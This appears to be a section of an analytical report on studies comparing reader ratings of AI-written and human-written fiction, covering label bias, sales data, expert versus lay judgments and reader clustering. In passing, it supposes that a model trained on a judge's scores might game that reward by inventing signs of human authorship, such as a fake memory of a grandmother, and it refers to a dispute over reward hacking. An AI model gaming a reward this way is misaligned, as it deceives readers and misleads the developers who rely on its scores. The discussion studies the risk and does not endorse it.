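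In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) gave 1,682 adults a short story to read and rate. People wrote three of the six stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on matching themes. The Beijing News (新京报) reported in *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026) that ChatGPT generated its versions from the human stories. If so, the human authors supplied the ideas, and the ratings mostly compare how well each side told them.

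Sears and Weisberg told half the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing they found it. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). The AI poems in Porter and Machery's study had a much larger lead, about 27% for overall quality among readers who knew nothing about authorship.

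News reports differ on how many stories each person read. Il Foglio reported six, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* and Holloway's *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings* both describe one story per person, as does Sears and Weisberg's own summary. The number matters because someone who reads six stories can compare them, and may notice if three end the same way, while someone who reads one can only compare it with whatever fiction they remember.

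In two follow-up experiments, 905 adults each read two stories on the same theme, one by a human and one by ChatGPT, and picked the one they thought a person had written. Accuracy was about 40% in one experiment and 52% in the other, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The 52% is close to chance, but guessing would almost never produce a score as low as 40% if around 450 people took part in that experiment. Those readers could apparently tell the stories apart, but most of them mistook ChatGPT's story for the human one.

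As with the poems, readers may have assumed that the stories they enjoyed more were written by humans. Sears and Weisberg found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were better at guessing who wrote the stories, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about fiction were not.

### Stories that explain themselves

Weisberg thinks readers rated the AI stories higher because AI writing tends to be clearer, more direct and easier to process. AI stories often state their theme outright, while human stories are more likely to leave the reader to work it out. Porter and Machery gave much the same explanation for poems.

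Suppose a story about a widower who still sets two places at the table ends when he puts the second plate back in the cupboard. Another version adds a sentence after this, saying that grief never leaves us but we learn to carry it. Someone who reads the story once, quickly, for a small payment may prefer the second version because it makes the story's meaning clear, while a reader who already understood why he put the plate away may find the extra sentence irritating.

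AI stories do seem to have this habit. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reported that researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind analyzed more than 50,000 AI stories and found that they "over-explain themes and favor tidy, single-track plots". Human stories had more morally ambiguous choices and more complicated timelines. If Weisberg is right, some of these differences are why general readers liked ChatGPT's stories, though the headline presents them as proof that AI stories are bad.

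The same disagreement affects how to interpret Baldo and colleagues' penalty for sentimental summing-up after a story's climax. If many lay readers like having the meaning spelled out, the judge was partly right to reward it, at least for a developer who wants to please those readers.

Weisberg's explanation is plausible but untested, because the human and AI stories differed in many ways. A researcher could test it by adding an explicit statement of the theme to each human story and deleting such statements from the AI ones. If the gap in ratings closed or reversed, readers were responding to the explicit theme. If the AI stories still rated higher, something else was responsible, such as smoother sentences or a happier ending.

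Either way, the explanation gives no more support than the one for poems did to the idea that general readers want ornate prose.

### The trouble with six stories

With 1,682 readers, Sears and Weisberg could measure quite precisely how people felt about these six stories. But they had only three human stories and three AI ones, and adding readers wouldn't make those stories more representative of human or AI fiction. If one of the human stories happened to be dull, it would lower the human ratings however many people read it.

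A rough calculation shows how much this matters. When different people read each story, the typical error in the gap between AI and human fiction follows from

error² = 2 × (story spread² ÷ stories per side + reader spread² ÷ readers per side)

The two spreads are standard deviations. The first measures how much stories by the same kind of author differ in their true average rating, and the second measures how much readers of the same story differ in their ratings. Suppose, using invented but not extreme figures, that the story spread is 0.5 points on a seven-point scale and the reader spread is 1.5.

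| Stories per side | Readers per side | Typical error in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 841 | 0.41 points |
| 3 | 8,410 | 0.41 points |
| 30 | 841 | 0.15 points |

Using ten times as many stories cuts the error by almost two thirds, but using ten times as many readers makes no visible difference. If the human stories averaged 5 out of 7, a 6% lead would be 0.3 points, which is smaller than the typical error with three stories per side. Matching the themes would have helped somewhat, since part of the difference between stories comes from their subjects. Still, even if ChatGPT's story had won all three pairs, that would happen by chance one time in eight.

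Studies of other stories give this result mixed support. Klinge and colleagues' readers also tended to prefer AI versions of ten competition stories. But professors Chu and Liu report in Down To Earth that, in experiments with more than 2,000 people, human stories were generally better at making readers feel carried into the story ("transporting" them). That is very close to what Sears and Weisberg meant by "absorbing", but they found the opposite.

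In another experiment, ChatGPT and 100 students wrote 200 stories from similar prompts, and 380 people each read one without knowing who had written it. Readers found ChatGPT's stories as novel and entertaining as the students' but felt less transported by them, which the researchers attributed to ChatGPT's using fewer personal pronouns. With about two readers per story, the experiment can't rank individual stories, but it represents each kind of writer far better than three stories can.

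Differences in the ChatGPT versions and human writers used may explain some of the conflict between these results. One experiment used three stories by skilled authors, another used 100 by students, and a third used ten from a competition. The gaps between the ratings of AI and human stories were modest in all of them. A general reader would often like a short story by ChatGPT about as much as one by a person.

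### A contest for fantasy fans

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a harder test on readers who care about the genre. He posted eight fantasy stories of about 350 words each and asked visitors to rate them and guess which were by AI, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. Professional authors, including Lawrence, wrote four of the stories. ChatGPT 5 wrote the other four on the same subject, according to the blog post *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*.

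The 964 people who voted rated the AI stories higher on average than the human ones, and their favorite was one of ChatGPT's. As a group, they correctly identified the author as human or AI for only three of the eight stories. Many were fans of Lawrence's novels, so they probably read much more fiction than the typical person recruited online. This makes it less likely that only people who rarely read enjoy AI stories.

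The contest was informal, and Lawrence presented it as an attempt to see where AI writing stood. The voters chose to take part, and there were only four stories per side. A 350-word story has little room for plot or character, and a novelist who writes 200,000-word fantasies may be unusually bad at that length. Readers knew that half the stories might be by AI, which could have changed how they read all eight.

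The contest bears on Heilig's complaint about empty phrases in fiction by GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT 5. Either Lawrence's four AI stories had few such phrases, or the voters didn't mind them enough to prefer the professionals' stories. Lawrence could find out which by asking some of the voters to reread their favorite story and explain every image in it. Expert readers might have judged the stories very differently, since trained writers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* strongly preferred human passages to those from models given only instructions and examples.

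### A human byline raises the rating

Sears and Weisberg's readers preferred the AI stories, but they rated a story higher when they thought a person had written it. AI stories that readers believed were written by people got the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that readers with a more positive view of AI rated stories labeled as AI more favorably.

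These are two separate preferences, one about the text and one about its author. Sears and Weisberg could separate them because each kind of story appeared under both labels. Here is how that works, with invented ratings:

| Story | Reader thinks a person wrote it | Reader thinks AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| By ChatGPT | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| By a person | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Readers rated the AI text 0.3 points higher than the human text when both had the same byline, but they rated either text 0.4 points higher when it had a human byline than when it had an AI one. If every label were honest, the human story would therefore score slightly higher, at 5.1 against 5.0. Whether these readers prefer AI or human stories depends on what they know when they rate them.

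The evidence that an AI label lowers ratings is much stronger than the evidence that readers prefer AI text. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, people read poems and stories by ChatGPT and rated them for quality, creativity and enjoyment. Some readers thought a person had written the text, and others knew it was by AI. The AI label lowered ratings throughout, as the researchers varied the narration (first or third person), the form (verse or prose), the emotional tone, and whether the characters were humans, aliens, animals or robots. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, the researchers' attempts to reduce the effect mostly failed.

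The words are identical in this kind of comparison, so the prose can't explain the lower ratings. Readers may feel that a story about grief means less if nobody grieved. Weisberg linked the preference for human labels to a wish for authenticity. This preference needn't be a mistake, since people also value a handwritten letter above a printed one with the same message. But ratings of labeled stories measure something a model can't improve by writing better.

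Language models share this bias toward text labeled human, and more strongly. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident in 99 ways, and GPT-4's versions of them. They asked 556 people and 13 models to judge the passages with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Labels shifted people's preferences toward the passage labeled human by 13.7 percentage points and the models' preferences by 34.3.

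This is compatible with Tutone and colleagues' result, in which a model judge scored AI stories above human ones on every measure, because that judge wasn't told who had written each story. A model can rate AI text highly when the source is hidden and still mark it down when the source is disclosed. Models probably picked up this bias against AI authorship from people, who have often called AI art soulless.

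The label bias matters less for training than its size suggests. The policy writes every story in a group, so a judge told this should lower all their scores by about the same amount, which cancels out. The bias could do more harm if the judge had no label and inferred from the prose whether the author was human. Stories that seemed human would then score higher, and the policy might learn to add signs of a human author, such as a made-up memory of the writer's grandmother. This is untested, but the effect of labels in Haverals and Martin's experiment gives some reason to check.

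### Would readers pay to finish the story?

Martin Abel and Reed Johnson of Bowdoin College tested whether people say they dislike AI fiction but read it anyway. Johnson describes the experiment in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025). They had GPT-4 write a short story in the style of Jason Brown, an author who teaches creative writing. All 654 participants read the beginning of this story. Half knew that AI had written it, and the other half believed Brown had.

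The readers who knew about the AI rated the story lower. Abel and Johnson then asked people how much of their payment for the experiment they would give up to read the ending, and how much time they would spend on a dull transcription task to read it. Readers offered about as much money and work for the ending when they knew the story was by AI as when they thought it was by Brown.

People's ratings may reflect their opinion of AI, while their choices reflect how much they want to know what happens. That is probably part of the explanation, but with about 327 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a drop in willingness to pay of a tenth of a standard deviation. Participants also made their offers after reading part of the story, and a reader who wants to know how that story ends may still avoid a new one labeled as AI-written.

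This experiment can't show whether people would pay more for better human writing, because nobody in it read a real story by Brown. It shows only that for one AI story, the byline affected ratings more than it affected behavior. Publishers seem to care more about authorship than these readers did. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) noted that authors accused of using AI have lost publishing deals or had their books withdrawn.

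### How AI novels sell

Sales data test readers' preferences with real purchases and longer works. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran AI-detection software on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre-fiction books sold on Amazon, mostly romance, fantasy, thrillers and science fiction, and matched the books to daily sales records. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text, so an official label can't explain the results. The table covers each book's pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale.

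| AI text detected | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% of the book | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

On average, books with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as books with none. They also made up only 10% of the top-selling 5% of books. We would expect them to sell better if readers simply liked AI fiction more. Reimers and Waldfogel, whose work Chakrabarty and colleagues discuss, also found that books flagged as AI from a 1,000-word preview earned lower ratings and sold less.

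But sales are an even less direct measure of taste in prose than ratings. People buy a novel before they have read most of it, based on its cover, description, price and reviews, or because they liked the author's last one. Someone who publishes dozens of AI books a year probably spends less on each cover and has fewer loyal readers per book. A careful author who used AI for a third of a novel would also be in the same group as someone who generated an entire book in an afternoon. If the quick books lowered the average, the low sales would reflect how people use AI more than what it can write.

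The highest-earning of these books sold 80,431 copies and brought in $643,000. Books with substantial AI text accounted for almost none of the sales in early 2023 and about 20% by the second quarter of 2026. Much of the rise came from the growing number of such books, but at least some readers must find a novel tolerable if it sells tens of thousands of copies.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how much of each top-selling book consisted of expressions that appeared in at most five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the internet. Top sellers with substantial AI text contained more of these expressions than those with none, and the more they contained, the more they tended to earn. Readers may have enjoyed phrases that originally came from human novelists, but the correlation could have other causes, such as a popular subgenre with its own vocabulary.

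All of these figures depend on the detection software. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. It cites an estimate that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, well above the share in Chakrabarty's sample, although the two samples covered different kinds of books. If detectors tend to miss AI text that an author has edited well, the best AI-assisted novels would count as human-written, and the gap in sales would look larger than it is.

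Data on whether people finish these books and then buy another by the same author would be more informative than sales figures. A reader who buys an AI novel and abandons it after three chapters still counts as a sale but probably didn't enjoy it. Buying the whole series is better evidence of enjoyment. Amazon pays authors in Kindle Unlimited, its subscription service, by the number of pages people read, so it could compare how far subscribers get in books with and without AI text that are similar in genre, price and length.

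## The same passages judged by trained writers and by general readers

In Ismayilzada and colleagues' experiment, experts preferred human stories and non-experts preferred AI ones, but the experts were only two psychology students. Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon recruited much better-qualified experts for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. Their experts and general readers disagreed about AI prose when the models had only instructions and examples. But when a model was trained further on one author's books, both groups preferred its prose to human prose. General readers liked AI prose even more after this training removed many of the habits that experts complained about, so their earlier approval is poor evidence that they enjoyed those habits.

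### Fifty authors, imitated by people and by models

The experts were 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts, the main graduate degree in creative writing in the United States. They imitated 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author, three writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of a scene the author had published. Each then wrote a version of the scene in up to 450 words, with no time limit, for $75.

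GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same materials, and each wrote one excerpt per author. These excerpts are the *prompted output*. All three models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best available.

The researchers also produced *fine-tuned output* for 30 of the authors, all living. They bought each author's books, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the passages. They left out of the training data the passage that the model would later imitate.

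The 28 writers judged the excerpts, though never their own, as did 516 college-educated people recruited online from the United States and Britain. Both groups saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt of the same scene, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair.

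### What the odds ratios mean

The researchers report their results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that readers favored the AI writing, and a ratio below 1 means that they favored the human writing. The percentages in the table show how often readers chose the AI excerpt.

| Type of AI text and question | Experts, odds ratio | Experts choosing AI | General readers, odds ratio | General readers choosing AI |
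|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

These odds ratios are easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a reader who picks the AI excerpt 75% of the time has odds of 3 for choosing AI. One might expect the researchers to report this as 3, but they entered every choice in their data twice, once for each excerpt in the pair. They then divided the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. For this reader that is 3 divided by ⅓, which is 9. Their figure is therefore the square of the ordinary odds:

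odds ratio = (share choosing AI ÷ share choosing human)²

An odds ratio of 8.16 means that experts chose the AI excerpt 2.86 times as often as the human one, or 74% of the time. Reading 8.16 as ordinary odds would give 89%. Experts chose human text only about two and a half times as often as prompted text, though the paper describes this as a "six- to eight-fold" preference.

Experts chose prompted AI text for quality about a quarter of the time, but chose fine-tuned AI text more than half the time. General readers already leaned toward the prompted text, and they leaned further toward the fine-tuned text. The gap between the two groups narrowed from 30 points to 12.

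*Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper by Chakrabarty and Dhillon, gives larger figures for the same experts. The experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of prompted pairs and the AI text in 62% of fine-tuned pairs. These figures count each pair once, by majority vote, which magnifies a preference. If three experts each independently choose the human text 73% of the time, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

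The companion paper had only 131 lay judges and found no significant difference between lay and expert verdicts on the fine-tuned text. With 516 general readers, the difference is significant. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the groups' tastes but did not close it.

General readers also disagreed widely with each other. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. For the quality of prompted text, it was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among general readers. The 57% is therefore an average of very different opinions about each pair, and a developer who aims to please general readers is aiming at that average. The 57% is close to the result of a *New York Times* quiz that the researchers cite, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages.

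### Were AI's quirks the reason experts objected?

The researchers think experts came to prefer the AI text because fine-tuning removed its recognizable quirks. Dhillon described these quirks as over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and a smoothness that didn't feel earned (University of Michigan School of Information, *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it*, 2026).

To test this explanation, the team ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that scores how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the prompted comparisons, experts were much less likely to choose excerpts with high scores.

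The team then used a *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the link between a text's Pangram score and experts' choices ran through a third factor. The main candidate was cliché density, the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to clichés. Claude Opus 4.1 listed possible clichés, and the team counted only those that two of the researchers both accepted. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link in the prompted comparisons and 1.3% after fine-tuning, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

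This is weaker support than it may seem. Clichés and two other features of style together explained only about 25% of the link, so most of what experts disliked was something else. Pangram also gave nearly all prompted text a very high score and nearly all human text a very low one, so the finding that experts avoided high-scoring text adds little to what their choices had already shown, that they preferred human text. Nearly every fine-tuned excerpt scored as human, which left little variation in the scores for clichés to explain, so the fall to 1.3% would probably have happened whatever had changed experts' minds.

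The experts' written reasons are more convincing. In GPT-4o's prompted imitation of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, a man nervously writes an email to tell everyone he is gay, and imagines reactions that "unspooled in unrelenting technicolor". One expert asked why technicolor would unspool. The phrase is a good example of an eyeball kick. All three experts preferred the human version of the scene to this imitation, but they also preferred the fine-tuned version to the human one.

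### Fine-tuning didn't always make the prose plainer

A cliché need not be ornate. The researchers' instructions to Claude gave "My heart raced" as an example of a cliché, and it is hardly ornate. Pangram's scores correlated at 0.60 with cliché density but only 0.10 with the number of adjectives. The team measured stale phrasing, so its disappearance doesn't show whether the fine-tuned prose was also less ornate.

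For some authors it clearly did. Han Kang's original scene of a woman giving birth alone in winter is very spare. In the prompted GPT-4o version, steam rises from a pot "like the last prayers of the desperate". The fine-tuned version mostly describes what the mother does with water, thread and scissors. Readers preferred the fine-tuned version to the human versions for quality 89% of the time.

The fine-tuned imitation of Marilynne Robinson uses a lot of figurative language, such as an absence so full of longing that it becomes a presence. Readers chose it 92% of the time. A lay judge praised one of its images as beautiful, and an expert admired the rhythm of its sentences. The fine-tuned Tulathimutte text is also showy, with jokes such as a "turbocharged Like button", and experts liked how well this style suited the character.

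These examples suggest that experts object to ornament that could appear in any story, whoever the narrator is, rather than to ornament as such. Lay readers can enjoy ornate prose too, at least when it is a good imitation of a writer known for it. A judge that simply counted metaphors couldn't distinguish the Robinson imitation from a bad one.

### What general readers were approving of

The effect of fine-tuning on general readers matters most to the dispute over reward hacking. Ordinary readers choose quirky AI prose over work by trained writers, but that doesn't mean they like the quirks, so their choice isn't enough to defend a model judge that rewards such prose.

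The table shows how often readers chose the AI text for quality. It lists each model separately because the prompted figures above are averages across three models, and only GPT-4o had a fine-tuned version.

| AI text | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% |

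After the quirks were removed from GPT-4o's prose, the share of general readers choosing it rose from 62% to 70%. If the quirks were what these readers enjoyed, removing them should have made the prose less popular, unless some other change made up for the loss. General readers must therefore have liked something else about the prose, either before or after the change.

The comparison between GPT-4o and Claude supports the same conclusion. Experts chose Claude's prompted text more than twice as often as GPT-4o's, while general readers chose the two about equally often. Whatever made GPT-4o's prose so much worse to experts seems to have neither pleased nor bothered general readers much.

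Lay judges may instead have liked its clarity, which they often gave as their reason. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. Another found the fine-tuned model's imitation of Tulathimutte hard to grasp and preferred the simpler human text. But the wording of the question may have encouraged such answers, since readers were told to consider how well ideas flow together and whether the writing is natural and smooth.

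The rise from 62% to 70% is also less certain than one would expect from the number of readers, because the published margins of error, two or three points, don't allow for the small number of excerpts. The fine-tuned models won between 49% and 93% of their quality comparisons, depending on the author. With only 30 authors, that variation gives the 70% figure alone a margin of error of nearly five points. The companion paper, which had a smaller group of lay judges, found no significant change in their verdicts on GPT-4o.

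So the true rise could be much smaller than eight points. Even a rise of zero would count against the idea that general readers love AI's quirks, since the prose would have lost most of those quirks and stayed just as popular.

### What else fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning did much more than remove quirks, so the experiment can't show whether general readers dislike them. Suppose fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's popularity with general readers by 8 points. Removing the quirks could have added 4 points and the other changes another 4. Or general readers could have liked the quirks, so that removing them lowered its popularity by 5 points while the other changes raised it by 13. The experiment does show that approval of prompted text isn't good evidence that readers like quirks.

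The most obvious other explanation is that readers were enjoying a celebrated author's style, since each fine-tuned model had learned from one such author's complete works. The results give this some support, because models that did better on style also tended to do better on quality, with a correlation of about 0.4 across the 30 authors. There were clear exceptions. The imitation of Kazuo Ishiguro won 94% of its style comparisons but only 49% for quality, while the Tulathimutte imitation won 18% for style and 56% for quality.

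Dhillon suggested that the model did poorly with Tulathimutte's style partly because Tulathimutte has published only two books, so it had less to learn from. That may be true for him, but across all the writers, the amount of text available had almost no relationship with the results. Dhillon also suggested that Tulathimutte's internet slang and sudden changes of tone are hard to copy, which seems a more likely explanation.

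Fine-tuned models also produced better details. In the summary of George Saunders's scene, a man sits in a parked car planning an assassination. In the fine-tuned model's version, he eats Lorna Doone shortbread cookies while justifying himself to God. One expert thought the cookies revealed his character and called the human version a political manifesto by comparison. A general reader could easily like the cookies without noticing whether the prose contained clichés.

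Copied phrases probably explain much less. The researchers measured the share of words in each fine-tuned excerpt that came from phrases in the author's books. The highest share was 10.2%, in the Ishiguro imitation, which was one of the two least successful on quality. Five excerpts, including the Saunders text, contained no such phrases.

The researchers also had GPT-4o correct the grammar and fix awkward or illogical passages in the fine-tuned excerpts, because fine-tuning sometimes produced mistakes. They generated a new excerpt when the first left out part of the scene or copied from the original. The human writers could revise as much as they liked, but the paper doesn't mention a similar cleanup of their work. Readers who value fluency would have noticed leftover errors, so the cleanup could account for a few points.

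The prompted excerpts covered all 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones covered only the 30 living authors. If living authors are easier to imitate well, or if the human writers did worse with them, the comparison with human writers was easier for the fine-tuned models than for the prompted ones.

A simpler experiment would have an editor remove only the clichés and explanatory last lines from GPT-4o's prompted excerpts, then ask general readers to choose between the original and edited versions. The researchers have published every choice, so anyone with the excerpts could also check whether general readers were less likely to choose the prompted texts with the most clichés. The published mediation analysis covers only experts, because general readers didn't avoid text that Pangram flagged.

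No reader compared a prompted excerpt directly with a fine-tuned one, and no model judge scored either. Because model judges tend to favor their own output, a judge might well rank the prompted version higher. If general readers and experts both chose the fine-tuned version, a developer who trained on that judge's score couldn't defend the result as what either group prefers.

### Experts who doubted their own judgment

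A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of the 28 writers for about an hour each. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of excerpts. In ten, another expert had chosen AI text over the writer's own. In the other five, the writer had chosen AI text over a colleague's.

Many found this upsetting. One was "pretty horrified" at failing to recognize AI writing. Another, who edits high school essays and felt they were good at spotting AI in them, called the fine-tuned excerpts surprising and frightening. A third began to doubt their command of language after losing to an imitation of Roxane Gay, an author they admire.

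Some experts also questioned the standards they had used. One realized they had looked mainly for readability and worried that they had picked the easier text over the more original one. Another said that when pieces are short and lack context, first reactions often decide the judgment, which favors smoother writing. If they are right, experts who judge quickly share some of the general readers' preference for polish, and training a model on such choices would optimize it for experts' first impressions.

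There are reasons to be cautious about these second thoughts. The writers saw only pairs that AI had won, although as a group they had chosen the human text in nearly three quarters of the prompted comparisons. A writer who saw a fair sample might have been more confident. They also began to doubt their reasons only after learning that the text was by AI, and a change of byline can lower people's opinion of identical words. An expert who liked the cookies in the Saunders imitation had a good reason to choose it, whoever wrote it.

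Other writers responded by valuing writing for a different reason. One described it as a way of seeing or thinking that AI eliminates. That may be a good reason to keep writing, but readers couldn't detect this benefit in a blind comparison, nor could judges reward it.

### Short scenes in someone else's voice

The human writers were paid to imitate other authors, which isn't what they do best. One said in the interviews that they saw the task partly as paid labor, and the researchers acknowledge that trained writers may not be especially good mimics. Losing to a model trained on every book Atwood wrote is therefore different from losing with their own stories.

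The researchers also left the imitated authors' original passages out of the comparison because readers might have recognized them or found them online. So the results don't show that anyone prefers an imitation of Robinson to Robinson's own writing. And because every scene came from a published book, the study didn't test whether the models could invent one.

The excerpts were also too short to test plot or character development. Dhillon told the University of Michigan School of Information he was fairly confident the imitation of voice would carry over to longer work, but keeping a whole book coherent was a bigger challenge. He expected a writer would have to steer the model scene by scene.

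Each fine-tuned model also contributed only one excerpt, so nobody could tell whether the Saunders model gives every assassin a snack.

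## What 101 readers rewarded in 1,471 stories

General readers and trained writers can disagree about the same passage, as they did over imitations of famous authors. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Guillermo Marco, Julio Gonzalo and Víctor Fresno argue that differences in taste largely explain why studies of AI fiction contradict one another. They reanalyzed five earlier datasets and found two groups of readers, one mostly lay and one mostly expert. If they are right, a model judge whose taste seems strange may simply share the taste of one of these groups. But the groups read very different texts, so it is hard to tell how much their tastes differ.

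### Five datasets, five sets of writers

The last column shows how often readers preferred the AI text.

| Texts | Human / AI texts | Readers | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses of about 80 words | 61 / 61 | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Stories from Reddit prompts | 96 / 960 | 10 online workers | – |
| Comic stories on a single prompt | 5 / 60 | 10 creative writing students | 23.0% |
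| Film synopses of about 600 words | 60 / 120 | 6 critics, editors and teachers | 13.1% |
| Short stories of 1,000 to 2,400 words | 12 / 36 | 7 writers, professors and agents | 2.2% |

The preference for AI falls as the readers' expertise rises, but the human writers also get better. Expertise could explain the conflict, but readers with identical tastes could have produced much the same pattern. The business students compared AI synopses with ones from sources such as Wikipedia, the critics compared GPT-4's with those of the novelist Patricio Pron, and the readers in the last row compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*.

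The AI writers differed too. The creative writing students read accounts of a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of John Kennedy Toole's *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Their 23% combines results from 12 models of very uneven ability. The best, GPT-4, outscored the human writers on most measures.

Chhun and colleagues used the Reddit stories to compare model and human ratings. Marco and colleagues don't chart an AI preference for these stories, but the online workers rated the human stories higher on every criterion. So one group of lay readers leaned toward AI stories while another preferred human ones. This is most likely because the online workers were reading stories by GPT-2 and other early systems, not because the groups had different tastes.

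### Why researchers might not want to average readers

*Perspectivism* treats disagreement between readers as information rather than error. *Predicting Literary Quality* (Bizzoni, Lassen and colleagues, 2022) describes a weak and a strong form. *Weak perspectivism* averages everyone's ratings, much as one might average several measurements of a table to get closer to its true length. *Strong perspectivism* keeps each reader's ratings separate, which preserves real differences but makes it harder to learn why some works, such as the *Aeneid*, have been admired for two thousand years.

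Bizzoni and colleagues prefer a *mild* version that averages only within groups of similar readers. They looked for such groups in 57,369 Danish book reviews. Newspaper reviewers gave books an average of 4.1 out of 6, and bloggers gave them 4.5. The newspapers' favorites were more often canonical works, while the bloggers' favorites included many romances.

Those differences needn't all come from taste. Bloggers usually pick books they expect to enjoy, while newspaper critics often don't, so bloggers might give higher ratings even if both groups judged each book the same way. Bizzoni and colleagues suggest this explanation.

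Marco and colleagues took the idea further by modeling each reader separately and then checking whether groups emerged.

### From ratings to a set of weights

They first measured 17 features of every text. These include sentence length, how deeply clauses nest, variety of vocabulary, readability, how evenly a text spreads across its topics, how much its emotional tone varies, and how many kinds of rhetorical device it uses.

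Next they rescaled each reader's scores so that the reader's lowest became 0 and their highest became 1:

rescaled score = (score − reader's lowest) ÷ (reader's highest − reader's lowest)

If a reader's scores run from 4 to 8, a 6 is rescaled to 0.5. This stops a reader who scores generously from looking like someone with different taste.

They then imagined each reader adding up a text's features, with more weight on some than on others:

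U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Here U is how much the reader values the text, each x is the amount of a feature in the text, and each w is the weight the reader gives that feature. Readers who weight features differently can disagree about the same text. In an invented example, Anna gives readability a weight of 0.8 and range of themes a weight of 0.2, while Ben does the reverse.

| | Story A | Story B |
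|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Range of themes | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Value to Anna | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Value to Ben | 0.42 | 0.72 |

Anna prefers story A and Ben prefers story B, although they agree on how readable each story is and how many themes it has. Averaging their scores gives 0.60 for both stories, which doesn't reflect either reader's preference.

Marco and colleagues got better predictions from a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees that vote, than from the sum. They trained a separate forest for each reader on every pair of texts that the reader had scored differently. The forest learned to use the difference in each feature to predict which text the reader preferred. For A and B, the differences are +0.5 for readability and −0.5 for themes.

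A forest gives each feature an *importance* instead of a weight. The importance measures how much the feature helped the trees separate preferred texts from the others. The researchers used a standard algorithm to sort the readers into two clusters based on these importances.

The paper reports that the forests did better than a simpler model, but it shows their accuracy only in a chart without exact numbers, so it isn't clear how well they predicted readers' choices. The test may also have been easy. The test pairs weren't used in training, but the individual texts could have appeared there in other pairs, so a forest could do well by learning which texts a reader liked. Each creative writing student rated 13 stories, fewer than the number of features. With so few texts, many different sets of feature importances could fit a reader's choices about equally well.

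### Surface-focused and holistic readers

The business students and online workers fell mostly into one cluster, readers the researchers call *surface-focused*. Sentence length, sentence complexity, variety of vocabulary and readability best predicted their choices. The critics and professional writers fell mostly into the other cluster, the *holistic* readers, whose choices depended more on the spread of topics, variation in sentence length, the variety of rhetorical devices and the emotional tone. The creative writing students were split between the two.

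The algorithm didn't know who was an expert, so it is striking that the clusters matched expertise so well.

The table compares averages for two of the datasets. Sentiment is higher when the tone is more positive.

| Average per text | Short synopses, people | Short synopses, AI | Long synopses, Pron | Long synopses, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 25.0 | 28.2 | 34.6 | 26.0 |
| Variation in sentence length | 9.8 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 16.9 |
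| Kinds of rhetorical device | 1.7 | 0.7 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Sentiment | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
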